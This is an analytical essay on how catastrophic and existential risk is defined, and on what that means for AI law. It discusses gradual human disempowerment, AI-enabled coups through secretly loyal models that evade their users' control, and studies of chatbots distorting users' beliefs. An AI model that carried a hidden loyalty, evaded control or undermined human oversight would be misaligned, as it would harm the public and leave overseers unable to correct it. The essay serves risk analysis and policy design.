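In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss would count as a global catastrophe, even if some regions escaped unharmed, while one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not. They deliberately left the definition vague between those figures, so it doesn't settle whether a cyberattack that killed 200,000 people would count. People nevertheless often cite the larger figures as a threshold.

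A 2016 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a much higher threshold. It covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". This is the 10% figure that Ord mentions, and at today's population it is about 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold.

COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by the 2008 figures but not by the 2016 definition. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the International Monetary Fund projected about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, both above the 2008 figures. The pandemic killed about 0.2% of humanity, far below the share the 2016 definition requires. The Second World War, which killed 3% or 4% of the people then alive, also fell short of that share.

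A threshold set as a share of the population keeps its meaning as the population changes. Ten million deaths was about 1% of humanity in 1800 and is about 0.12% now. Dollar thresholds become outdated even faster, and definitions differ widely in how they equate money with lives. Bostrom and Ćirković's thresholds for deaths and dollar damage imply $1 million per death, while SB 53's imply $20 million per casualty.

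The 10% definition suits people who study collapse and recovery, because a society that loses a tenth of its population might lose much else too. It would be a poor guide to most of the AI risks that companies test for. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would fall well short of the threshold, so a developer that prepared only for global catastrophes in this sense could ignore one. The bloodless handover would kill no one, so whether it qualifies depends on what "comparable impact" means in the report.

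## Definitions based on humanity's lost potential

Some philosophers measure a disaster by the good future it permanently prevents. They would readily call the bloodless handover a catastrophe, at least if it led to a much worse world. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord wrote the best-known definitions of this kind, and Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, has examined how precisely the idea can be stated.

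### What Bostrom and Ord count

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, and Bostrom gave the example of a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. The definition does cover a world government that used advanced surveillance to hold power for ever and block all further progress, even if it killed nobody.

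Bostrom's 2013 version refers to *premature* extinction, so a species that dies out after a long and successful history has not suffered an existential catastrophe. It also refers to potential for "desirable" development, which makes the value judgement explicit. He sorted the possible outcomes into four classes, using "technological maturity" to mean a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

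- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** people survive but never reach maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is terrible and beyond repair. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich world with nobody to enjoy it.
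- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth. If our descendants evolved into another species and flourished, he would not call that extinction. The 2022 US Act, by contrast, counts only human extinction as existential.

Ord's book *The Precipice* uses a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a "dystopia" in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a form with little or no value. It excludes even a new dark age if people could recover from it. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Most of humanity's potential must be gone, but a case still counts if a remote chance of recovery remains.

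Some catastrophes under Ord's definition would look peaceful, as Convergence Analysis points out. Locking in the present state of the world would count if humanity could do far better. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may be happy for years before the harm appears. A world that never recognised some grave injustice would also count, as would one where people chose to replace themselves with machines that can't feel. Ord dates a slow catastrophe from the point of no return. If an irreversible decision in 2030 ruined the world in 2300, the catastrophe would have happened in 2030, perhaps without anybody noticing.

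### Parfit's two wars

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

With 8.2 billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would leave 82 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. Killing the survivors too would add only 1% to the death toll of about 8.1 billion. Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors needed 10,000 years to rebuild, humanity would lose a hundred-thousandth of that time, whereas if everyone died it would lose all of it.

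Parfit's argument assumes that the 82 million survivors could recover. In 2002 Bostrom worried that modern civilisation may have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need. By 2013 he thought that anyone predicting a permanent collapse would have to explain why recovery wouldn't happen eventually. If the survivors couldn't recover, the smaller war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the two outcomes would be much closer in how bad they are.

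The argument also assumes that it is a loss when people who could have lived never exist. Some philosophers hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. On that view the larger war is still horrific, but the missing billion years may not make it much worse. There are other reasons to care about extinction, though. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, sees the future of humanity as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a more just society. Extinction would end that project, and this would be a loss even if we didn't count the future lives.

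### When a death count is enough

People who care only about those alive today still have good reason to worry about extinction. A 1% risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people amounts to 10 expected deaths. A 0.01% risk of extinction is a hundred times less likely but amounts to 820,000 expected deaths. The expected deaths would be equal only if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 820 million.

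Ranking catastrophes by death count can still give a different order from ranking them by lost potential. The last column of this table uses Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, 10 million billion, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Expected loss of future lives |
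|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Almost none |
| Pandemic followed by full recovery | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million | Comparatively small |
| Extinction | 0.01% | 8.2 billion | 820,000 | 1 trillion |
| Permanent bloodless takeover | 0.01% | None | 0 | Equivalent to as much as 1 trillion |

The pandemic is about twelve times as serious as the risk of extinction when measured by expected deaths, but extinction is far more serious when measured by lost potential. The takeover scores zero on a death count however likely it is, as would a virus that left everyone healthy but infertile. A regulator who accepted only the death count would therefore still take extinction by AI seriously, but would have no reason to worry about a permanent takeover that killed no one.

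### Greaves's search for a precise definition

Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines "potential" precisely. Greaves tries to do so by proposing a definition, looking for a case it gets wrong, and revising it.

**Extinction.** Greaves starts with the extinction of the human species. But our species will inevitably die out some day, possibly by evolving into something better. She therefore tries the *premature* extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. This definition covers descendants of any kind, and doesn't count people leaving Earth and thriving elsewhere as a catastrophe. It still excludes a permanent global dictatorship, and a nuclear war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level forever. To include them, Greaves uses premature extinction as a benchmark and looks for events that are about as bad.

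**Lost value.** The next candidate defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value against a baseline in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if the delay changed who met whom, and one of the people born as a result founded a permanent world dictatorship a century later. That sounds strange, but Greaves doesn't think it is a fatal objection, since nobody could have predicted the outcome or would have had a reason to stop you from helping. She notes that requiring the loss to be predictable would already bring the definition close to one based on expected value.

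**Lost expected value.** Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves has to say what it means for an event to lower it. She could compare expectations before and after people learn that the event has happened, but her "secret lock-in" case shows the problem with this. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people hope to overthrow it, not knowing that its AI technology makes it permanent. When they find out years later, their expectations collapse, so the discovery would count as the catastrophe, even though the takeover was the real catastrophe.

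Greaves proposes asking what an event would *cause* instead of what it would reveal, an operation called counterfactual imaging. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe. Catastrophes that everyone already knows about remain a puzzle, because they have already lowered expectations and can't lower them again. Greaves would judge such an event by the evidence people had before it happened. She also considers using objective probabilities, which would avoid the puzzle but require her to say which scientific theory supplies them.

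Humanity's "potential" could mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves rejects this reading using the example of a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so humanity has lost no potential on this reading, even though a free future has become very unlikely. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible. That reading excludes too many catastrophes, because dictatorships are frightening precisely when people aren't expected to act wisely. She concludes that the best reading is expected value, so a definition might as well use that term.

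In Greaves's last case, a sadist creates an enormous number of people who live in torment and are all dead by 2200, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction. Greaves suggests excluding this case by requiring the loss to be permanent, mainly to keep attention on realistic dangers. Her preferred definition is an event that permanently destroys "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She says the fraction could be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

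An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choices she leaves open. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, and people give the good future an 80% chance and extinction a 20% chance. The expected value is 80. Now suppose a dictatorship takes over, and the future is worth 5 if it lasts and 100 if it falls.

- If there is a 1% chance that it will fall, the expected value drops to about 6, a loss of 93%. The takeover is an existential catastrophe on either threshold.
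- If there is a 30% chance that it will fall, the expected value drops to 33.5, a loss of 58%. The takeover is a catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%.

The best possible future is worth 100 throughout. Greaves would still call the dictatorship a catastrophe even if it fell. She suggests calling the escape an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future.

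### Whose idea of a good future?

Greaves's definition requires someone to judge how good each future would be. Torres (2015) argues in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that no fact could settle a dispute about what humanity's potential is. A transhumanist, who hopes technology will turn people into something better, may think humanity would fulfil its potential by colonising space, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it can do so only by going back to hunting and gathering.

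Torres also imagines computer minds, all copied from one religious extremist, that kill every human and then build a magnificent civilisation. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and its potential may be intact, so no existential catastrophe has occurred under Bostrom's wording. Torres's tentative solution is to specify the people or successors we care about. This correctly counts the killing as an existential catastrophe, but makes the value judgement even more explicit.

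Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue more broadly against what they call the techno-utopian approach. They say it combines the minority views that there is value in becoming posthuman, that the best world has the largest total of well-being, and that effects on the far future can outweigh almost everything else. They point out that, under Bostrom's classes, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. They doubt that many people would accept this classification. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view may be correct, but they think it is risky to rely on one alone when the subject affects everybody.

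Their example of the peaceful billion years is strong, because legislators could hardly explain to voters why such a future belongs in the same category as annihilation. Ord's comparison with the uneducated child doesn't help much here, because most adults roughly agree on what a child needs to learn, and there is no similar agreement about civilisations.

Bostrom replies that some cases are uncontroversial, such as a few survivors scraping a living in a wrecked ecosystem. He adds that people can oppose existential catastrophe for reasons unrelated to total well-being, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. His best reply is that if nobody yet knows which futures are best, people have a strong reason to preserve their descendants' ability to find out and change course. This requires agreement only on keeping options open, which is much easier to get than agreement on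 which future is best. It also suggests a better way to judge the peaceful billion years than Bostrom's own classes do. It is hard to see what anyone lost if each generation chose that life and could have chosen otherwise, but something important was lost if a regime made the choice once and nobody could ever revisit it, even if the result was pleasant.

The permanence requirement can also be criticised for excluding some horrors. Torres objects that crippling a civilisation for millions of years would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition if the civilisation eventually recovered. Bostrom himself calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with losing the whole future.

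### A loss nobody can observe

Lost potential can stay hidden forever, as in Greaves's secret lock-in, where the population might never learn that it had suffered an existential catastrophe. Her preferred definition also depends on what evidence the person applying it has. An intelligence official who has seen the regime's AI technology could correctly call the takeover an existential catastrophe, while a judge who hasn't seen it could correctly deny this. Philosophers can accept that result, but it would be a serious problem in a statute.

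Defenders can reply that every risk assessment deals with things nobody has observed, including California's forecasts of 50 casualties. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that might be home to a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty. He adds that we can't learn from a failure that would be final.

A definition based on lost potential supports assessing existential risks in advance, but no court could decide afterwards whether a company had destroyed 90% of the expected value of humanity's future. Even a duty to assess these risks would be hard to enforce, because two companies could disagree by a factor of a thousand about both the probability and the value, and an inspector could not show that either was wrong.

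### Could it justify anything?

Critics also fear what governments might do in the name of humanity's future. Using the cautious estimate of future lives, Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. An official who took this literally could justify sacrificing tens of millions of people for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

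Bostrom has discussed drastic measures himself. In 2002 he imagined a laboratory inventing a machine that could soon let any fanatic build tiny robots able to destroy the biosphere. He argued that if a country refused to control the technology and all persuasion failed, other states should be ready to use force against it, even before it had attacked anyone. His 2013 paper says some future dangers might require every state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the approach recommends dangerous policies and that governments could easily misuse it.

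But the same paper warns that people could exploit speculative risks to justify oppressive security agencies and the loss of civil liberties. Bostrom notes that a repressive world regime could be an existential catastrophe, so anyone applying his definition has to count the danger of tyranny too. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his later argument about surveillance. In a discussion of that essay, a reader pointed out that Bostrom presents the benefit of surveillance as one reason to weigh against others. The essay's author partly agreed but still thought the argument was wrong.

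This reply shows that the definition doesn't automatically favour a police state. But a practical problem remains, because governments tend to see the dangers they are fighting more clearly than the danger they pose themselves. Bostrom accepts that there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe, and any official who borrowed his definition would need to accept that too.

*High risk, low reward* disputes the arithmetic instead. According to an online summary, the paper considers what happens if extinction remains a danger in every century. Suppose each century carries a 20% risk of extinction and all centuries that humanity survives are equally valuable. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries. Removing all risk for this century would raise that to five, a gain of one century instead of ten million. If the risk were 1% per century, the expected future would be much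 longer, but the gain would still be one century.

The value of surviving this century depends mainly on whether the danger will pass. Ord thinks humanity will either learn to protect itself over the next few centuries or, in all likelihood, lose its potential forever. Bostrom expects the risk to fall once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, because no disaster on one planet could then kill everyone. If they are right, surviving this century is worth far more than the century itself. A law should not and need not depend on this prediction, because even one century of human life justifies a great deal of caution.

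### Surviving with a poor future

Recent work questions whether even people who care mainly about the far future should follow maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In the series *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues for paying more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. He writes in its introduction, Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that survival alone would probably bring only a small fraction of the value humanity could achieve.

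*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense only if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, and that many could fall in between. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can influence which ones do.

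Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity survives, and that survival leads to a future worth 30 out of a possible 100. The expected value is 24. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 30, while improving the surviving future from 30 to 45 would raise it to 36, twice the gain. But a definition that requires a 90% loss would not count a future worth 30 as an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis calls such lasting but less drastic losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and stresses that they can still be important.

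One reader replied in a comment on *Against Maxipok* that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave less than a tenth of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok already covers the main cases. Nobody has evidence that could settle how good a typical locked-in future would be, but the dispute shows a weakness of any yes-or-no category. A threshold of losing 90% of the future's value is arbitrary in the same way as a threshold of 50 deaths, and it is much harder to tell whether an event crosses it.

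According to an online summary of *Better Futures*, MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that nobody knows how much people can improve the far future. He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future. This is close to Bostrom's advice to keep options open, though the two disagree about maxipok.

### What a regulator could use instead

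Greaves describes how to make a value-based definition more practical by replacing its evaluative words with descriptive ones that pick out the important real cases, though the resulting definition is narrower. For AI rules, the obvious descriptive replacements are irreversibility and the loss of the ability to correct mistakes.

Irreversibility alone is too broad to define catastrophe. Every death is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, but it may do no harm if the model is weak. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this problem by treating irreversibility as one consideration among several. Anthropic avoids it by asking whether sabotage would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

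The ability to correct mistakes is closer to what Bostrom and MacAskill want to protect, and officials can test it without estimating a death toll or agreeing on the best future for humanity. Suppose an electricity company wants to let an AI system run a national grid. An inspector could ask who, apart from the system itself, would notice if it began to behave badly, and who has the legal power to overrule it. The inspector could then have the company switch the system off and run the grid without it for a day. If the staff no longer know how, or if the system controls its own off switch, the handover is already hard to undo.

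Such a test would catch the bloodless handover, but it couldn't replace a harm threshold, because an engineered virus could kill 5 million people and leave every parliament and court working. The rule would also have to protect people's power to overrule machines without weakening commitments that ought to be hard to undo, such as a constitutional ban on slavery. It also matters who holds that power, because a dictator could keep the ability to switch off any AI system and correct mistakes after the public had lost it.

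The inspection also covers one system at a time. The systems used in a country's grid, tax office and courts could each pass, and people could still gradually stop overruling them.

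## Harms that never arrive as a single incident

A gradual handover like that could happen without any event that a company would have to report. Many small harms could also weaken a society until an ordinary shock makes it collapse. Or a small group could seize a government in one night, killing few people, using AI that follows every instruction. California's formula leaves out most of these cases, for different reasons.

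### Small harms and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a "decisive" catastrophe, an extremely capable AI abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin. In an "accumulative" one, many less severe disruptions wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

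The accumulative version depends on harms making one another worse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2035, nobody can reliably tell real recordings from AI fakes, criminals break in through connected household devices, and trust falls. Suppose people in that world have seen three convincing fake announcements of bank failures. If the central bank then truthfully says their money is safe, they may not believe it, and a rumour that would once have faded in a day could cause a bank run.

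In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first presented at a conference in 2016, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) similarly argue that research on existential risk concentrates too much on single events. They treat risk as the product of a hazard (such as a cyberattack), people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability once it reaches them. Suppose a severe cyberattack has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, a 1 in 2 chance of reaching essential services, and then a 1 in 100 chance of causing a permanent collapse. The risk of collapse is 1 in 10,000 a year. If every essential service comes to depend on the same AI systems, and staff forget how to work without them, an attack might always reach those services and have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a collapse. The risk would then be 1 in 500 a year, twenty times as high, although attacks are no more common.

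Under SB 53, each of the small harms falls below the threshold, and the single-incident rule means they can't be added together. The collapse could easily kill more than 50 people in one incident. But a drought or a bank rumour might set it off when no model is doing any of the things the law lists, so dropping the single-incident rule would not be enough to make the law cover the collapse.

Other laws, including those on fraud, hacking, privacy and discrimination, already cover most of the small harms. They deal with one wrong at a time, and the officials who enforce them don't have to consider whether the harms together are weakening the country. Britain's analysis of chronic risks comes closer to assessing that combined effect, but it imposes no duties on companies.

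Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the harms worse but leave out the strikes, lawsuits and protest movements that might stop a society's slide into disaster. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions in a note that negative feedback can contain a crisis and leaves open how to recognise the point where it no longer does. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the slide is likely, but doesn't show that it is impossible. Jedlička also allows that conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could cause worse disruption than the AI itself.

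### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI tries to take power.

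American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, so the shift to AI begins before it can do the work. People might still grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

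Beliefs that destroyed their believers usually died out with them, which gave culture a natural safeguard. AI systems weaken it because they can write, spread and respond to ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models easily fall into similar behaviour with a few lines of prompting. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where disempowerment starts, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate.

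A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep some of their goodwill, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its cities with AI would need much less goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments share a good deal of their oil money with citizens and tolerate little political opposition, which is closer to the comfortable powerlessness that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

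Fixing one system can weaken another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve much of the economic problem, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes several of these steps in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the AI's owners, who are human. People with money would still decide which films and companions they pay for. The main countries and AI companies have only dozens of leaders, he adds, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that outcomes where all humans lose power despite technically aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe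 from misaligned AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

The disagreement is about whether formal ownership continues to give real control. Britain's tax authority works in the king's name, but the king has no say in what it collects. However, English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and an overthrow, which were obvious at the time. The comparison supports the claim that formal titles can lose their power, but not that this happens without people noticing.

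*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models paths to full automation, and on some of them workers' income collapses. Because decision-makers foresee the collapse, the optimal level of reliance on workers' savings can start falling earlier, while those savings are still useful. This makes it plausible that institutions could lose interest in people before that collapse, but a model can't show that this has begun.

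The best data so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, judgements that weren't really the user's own, or actions at odds with the user's values. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Even at a rate of 1 in 2,000, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 50,000 such cases a day. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

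Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which suggests that competition for users could make the problem worse. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though different kinds of people may have been sending feedback. These findings don't show whether companies or governments need people less than before.

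Gradual disempowerment falls outside every main clause of the American formula. It may involve no deaths and no single incident, and the models take none of the listed pathways because they do lawful work that their owners asked for. Deleting any one clause would not bring it under the formula, because the others would still exclude it.

Other laws protect parts of what people might lose. European data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human, but a board that approves whatever its AI recommends still complies. The EU's Code of Practice at least lists the concentration of power as a possible systemic risk.

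### Seizing power with AI

Davidson also studied how a few people might take power deliberately. In April 2025 he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a Forethought report called *AI-Enabled Coups*. Coup plotters have always needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan. The report describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state or other leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
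- Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would remain when an army or government began to use them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A regime that took power this way might last much longer than past dictatorships, which have fallen when soldiers refused orders, strikes stopped the economy, or the ruler died without an accepted heir. AI police might never refuse orders, AI workers might never strike, and a model could go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. If nobody could ever remove the regime, a coup with few deaths could meet Ord's test by destroying humanity's long-term potential. No government has had such tools, so we can only guess whether the regime would be permanent. Foreign rivals might still defeat it, or its systems might fail.

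Suppose a president buys 50,000 AI-controlled drones for the army, has engineers set them to obey only the president's office, and uses them to shut down Congress, killing 200 people in one night. The attack exceeds California's threshold in a single incident. But the drones carry ordinary explosives, a human directs them, and they obey their user, so the attack fits none of the three pathways.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." Legislators added this exclusion late in the process, according to the California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis. In this case, buying the drones and changing their software might each be lawful, so a company could leave the risk from those steps out of its assessment. The exclusion wouldn't cover closing Congress, which would be unlawful. But if the coup succeeded,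 judges chosen by the new government would probably decide what had been lawful.

A secret loyalty fits the definition much better. If the army uses a model that secretly serves its developer's chief executive, the model is evading its user's control, which is one of the pathways the law lists. A coup that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people in one incident could meet the definition, and a bloodless coup would be excluded only because it fell below the casualty threshold. A developer that reads the law carefully therefore already has a reason to look for secret loyalties.

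American law punishes treason and seditious conspiracy, and limits the use of the army as a police force. These laws can be enforced after a failed coup, but the leaders of a successful one are unlikely to enforce them against themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that, before any coup attempt, developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and share the most powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

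### The case for leaving slow harms out

The strongest reason to keep slow harms out of catastrophe law is that the definition of catastrophe can trigger sweeping government powers. If "catastrophic risk" included a serious erosion of human influence, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of such erosion. A hostile administration could claim that a chatbot was eroding human influence because it helped the opposition write speeches, and a court would struggle to find a clear legal standard for rejecting that claim.

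The tools for preventing one catastrophe can contribute to another. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could help governments find someone engineering a pandemic, but would also help a totalitarian regime identify people to repress. It might reveal the hidden weapons that nuclear deterrence depends on. They also warn that widespread anxiety about technology could lead to rushed and counterproductive regulation.

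Adding slow harms to the federal definition could reduce protection, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act would then stop states from passing their own transparency and audit rules for those harms.

A frontier developer may also be the wrong company to regulate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single responsible AI system or defining event. Much of managing it would fall to those who decide how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. If 10,000 employers replace their accountants with AI, the developer of one of the models they use can't do much about the total number of jobs lost.

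The evidence is thin as well, and Davidson argues this is a reason to wait. Slow harms give people time to understand them and respond, whereas a coup may be over before anyone can act. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process could damage the means of response, such as elections and independent media. The same fear is behind the proposal that governments pass a tax on AI use while they still have reasons to look after citizens.

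Laws based on incidents could also divert attention from slow harms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049, describes governments that keep responding to visible crises while people's influence shrinks unnoticed. These concerns justify measuring slow harms now, but not letting an official shut down a model over such harms, because measurement requires much less agreement about what counts as a catastrophe.

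### Could an indicator become a rule?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, but they don't know at what point a loss of influence becomes critical. Most of the measures would be more useful as published statistics than as legal triggers.

| Indicator | What it might show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | How much of the economy runs without human work | Separating AI's output from that of other machines and software |
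| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Whether managers still steer companies | A manager's signature can hide a model's choice |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | How much money moves without human approval | Sellers may not know that the buyer is an AI |
| Human share of popular content | Whether people still shape culture | Much work will mix the two |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether citizens can understand the law | Laws were hard to read long before AI |

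Labour's share of national income is the easiest indicator to adopt because governments already publish it, but it may give a late warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before full automation. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* notes that, in most estimates, firms don't easily replace workers with equipment. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using only 5% more equipment per worker, wages make up a larger share of income than before. AI that can do a whole job could end that pattern quickly, so a steady labour share wouldn't prove that people were safe. Monopoly or high oil prices can also reduce the share, so a fall wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

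A law could still use labour's share of income if it placed the duty on the government. American unemployment insurance has a similar trigger, which adds extra weeks of benefits automatically when a state's unemployment figures pass set levels. Congress could order the Treasury to propose new taxes or payments if labour's share stayed below 50% for two years. Nobody would have to prove what caused the fall. The 50% threshold would be as arbitrary as SB 53's threshold of 50 people, but crossing it would only lead to a proposal that legislators could reject.

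A broader index of welfare doesn't solve the problem. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) proposes a computable measure with a minimum level for use in AI governance, but warns in its limitations section that an economy could be above the minimum while already contracting. The formula also treats its parameters as fixed, though they change with automation and inequality, so a legislature would have to keep revising it.

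The human role in decisions is easier to test within one organisation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual loss of control over military AI still lacks a formal definition, and that people may not detect it until they have already given up authority. It suggests tracking changes over time. An army could record how long officers take to review each target a model suggests and how often they reject the suggestions. An officer who approves 5,000 suggestions in an eight-hour day spends an average of less than six seconds on each.

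A falling rejection rate could mean that officers have stopped thinking or that the model has improved. Planting deliberate mistakes among the model's suggestions can show which. Airport security staff are already tested in a similar way, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. An army could plant wrong suggestions in exercises, and a tax office could plant wrong assessments. If staff caught 80% of the errors one year and 30% the next, they would be losing the ability to oversee the system, however good its ordinary results were. A rule could require these tests and set a minimum score without mentioning catastrophe.

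Reversibility tests check whether people could take a function back from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of meaningful influence and no realistic way to restore it, so handing over a task temporarily doesn't qualify. The paper also describes a score for human agency from 0 to 1, but doesn't specify how influence is divided among people. A score of 0.6 could describe a democracy or a country where one family decides everything, so the score couldn't be used in a statute.

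The condition about restoration could be tested with a yearly drill, like the one for the electricity grid, in which each public agency runs its essential services without AI. Separate drills would miss cases where many services depend on the same company, but a central register of which company's model runs each service would reveal them. Legislators could then limit how many essential services rely on one company.

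Such drills would cost money, and agencies would be tempted to keep a few trained people just for the annual test. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit on AI gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A country that kept human staff in its army could fall behind one that didn't, so the rule would be easier to maintain for courts and tax offices than for weapons.

Tests for secret loyalties are the precaution against these harms that fits most easily into laws for frontier developers, because a developer controls the training and can let outsiders examine the model. Illinois could ask for these tests without changing its definition of catastrophic risk, because the definition already lists evading a user's control as a pathway. Its independent auditors could then check whether each company had run them.

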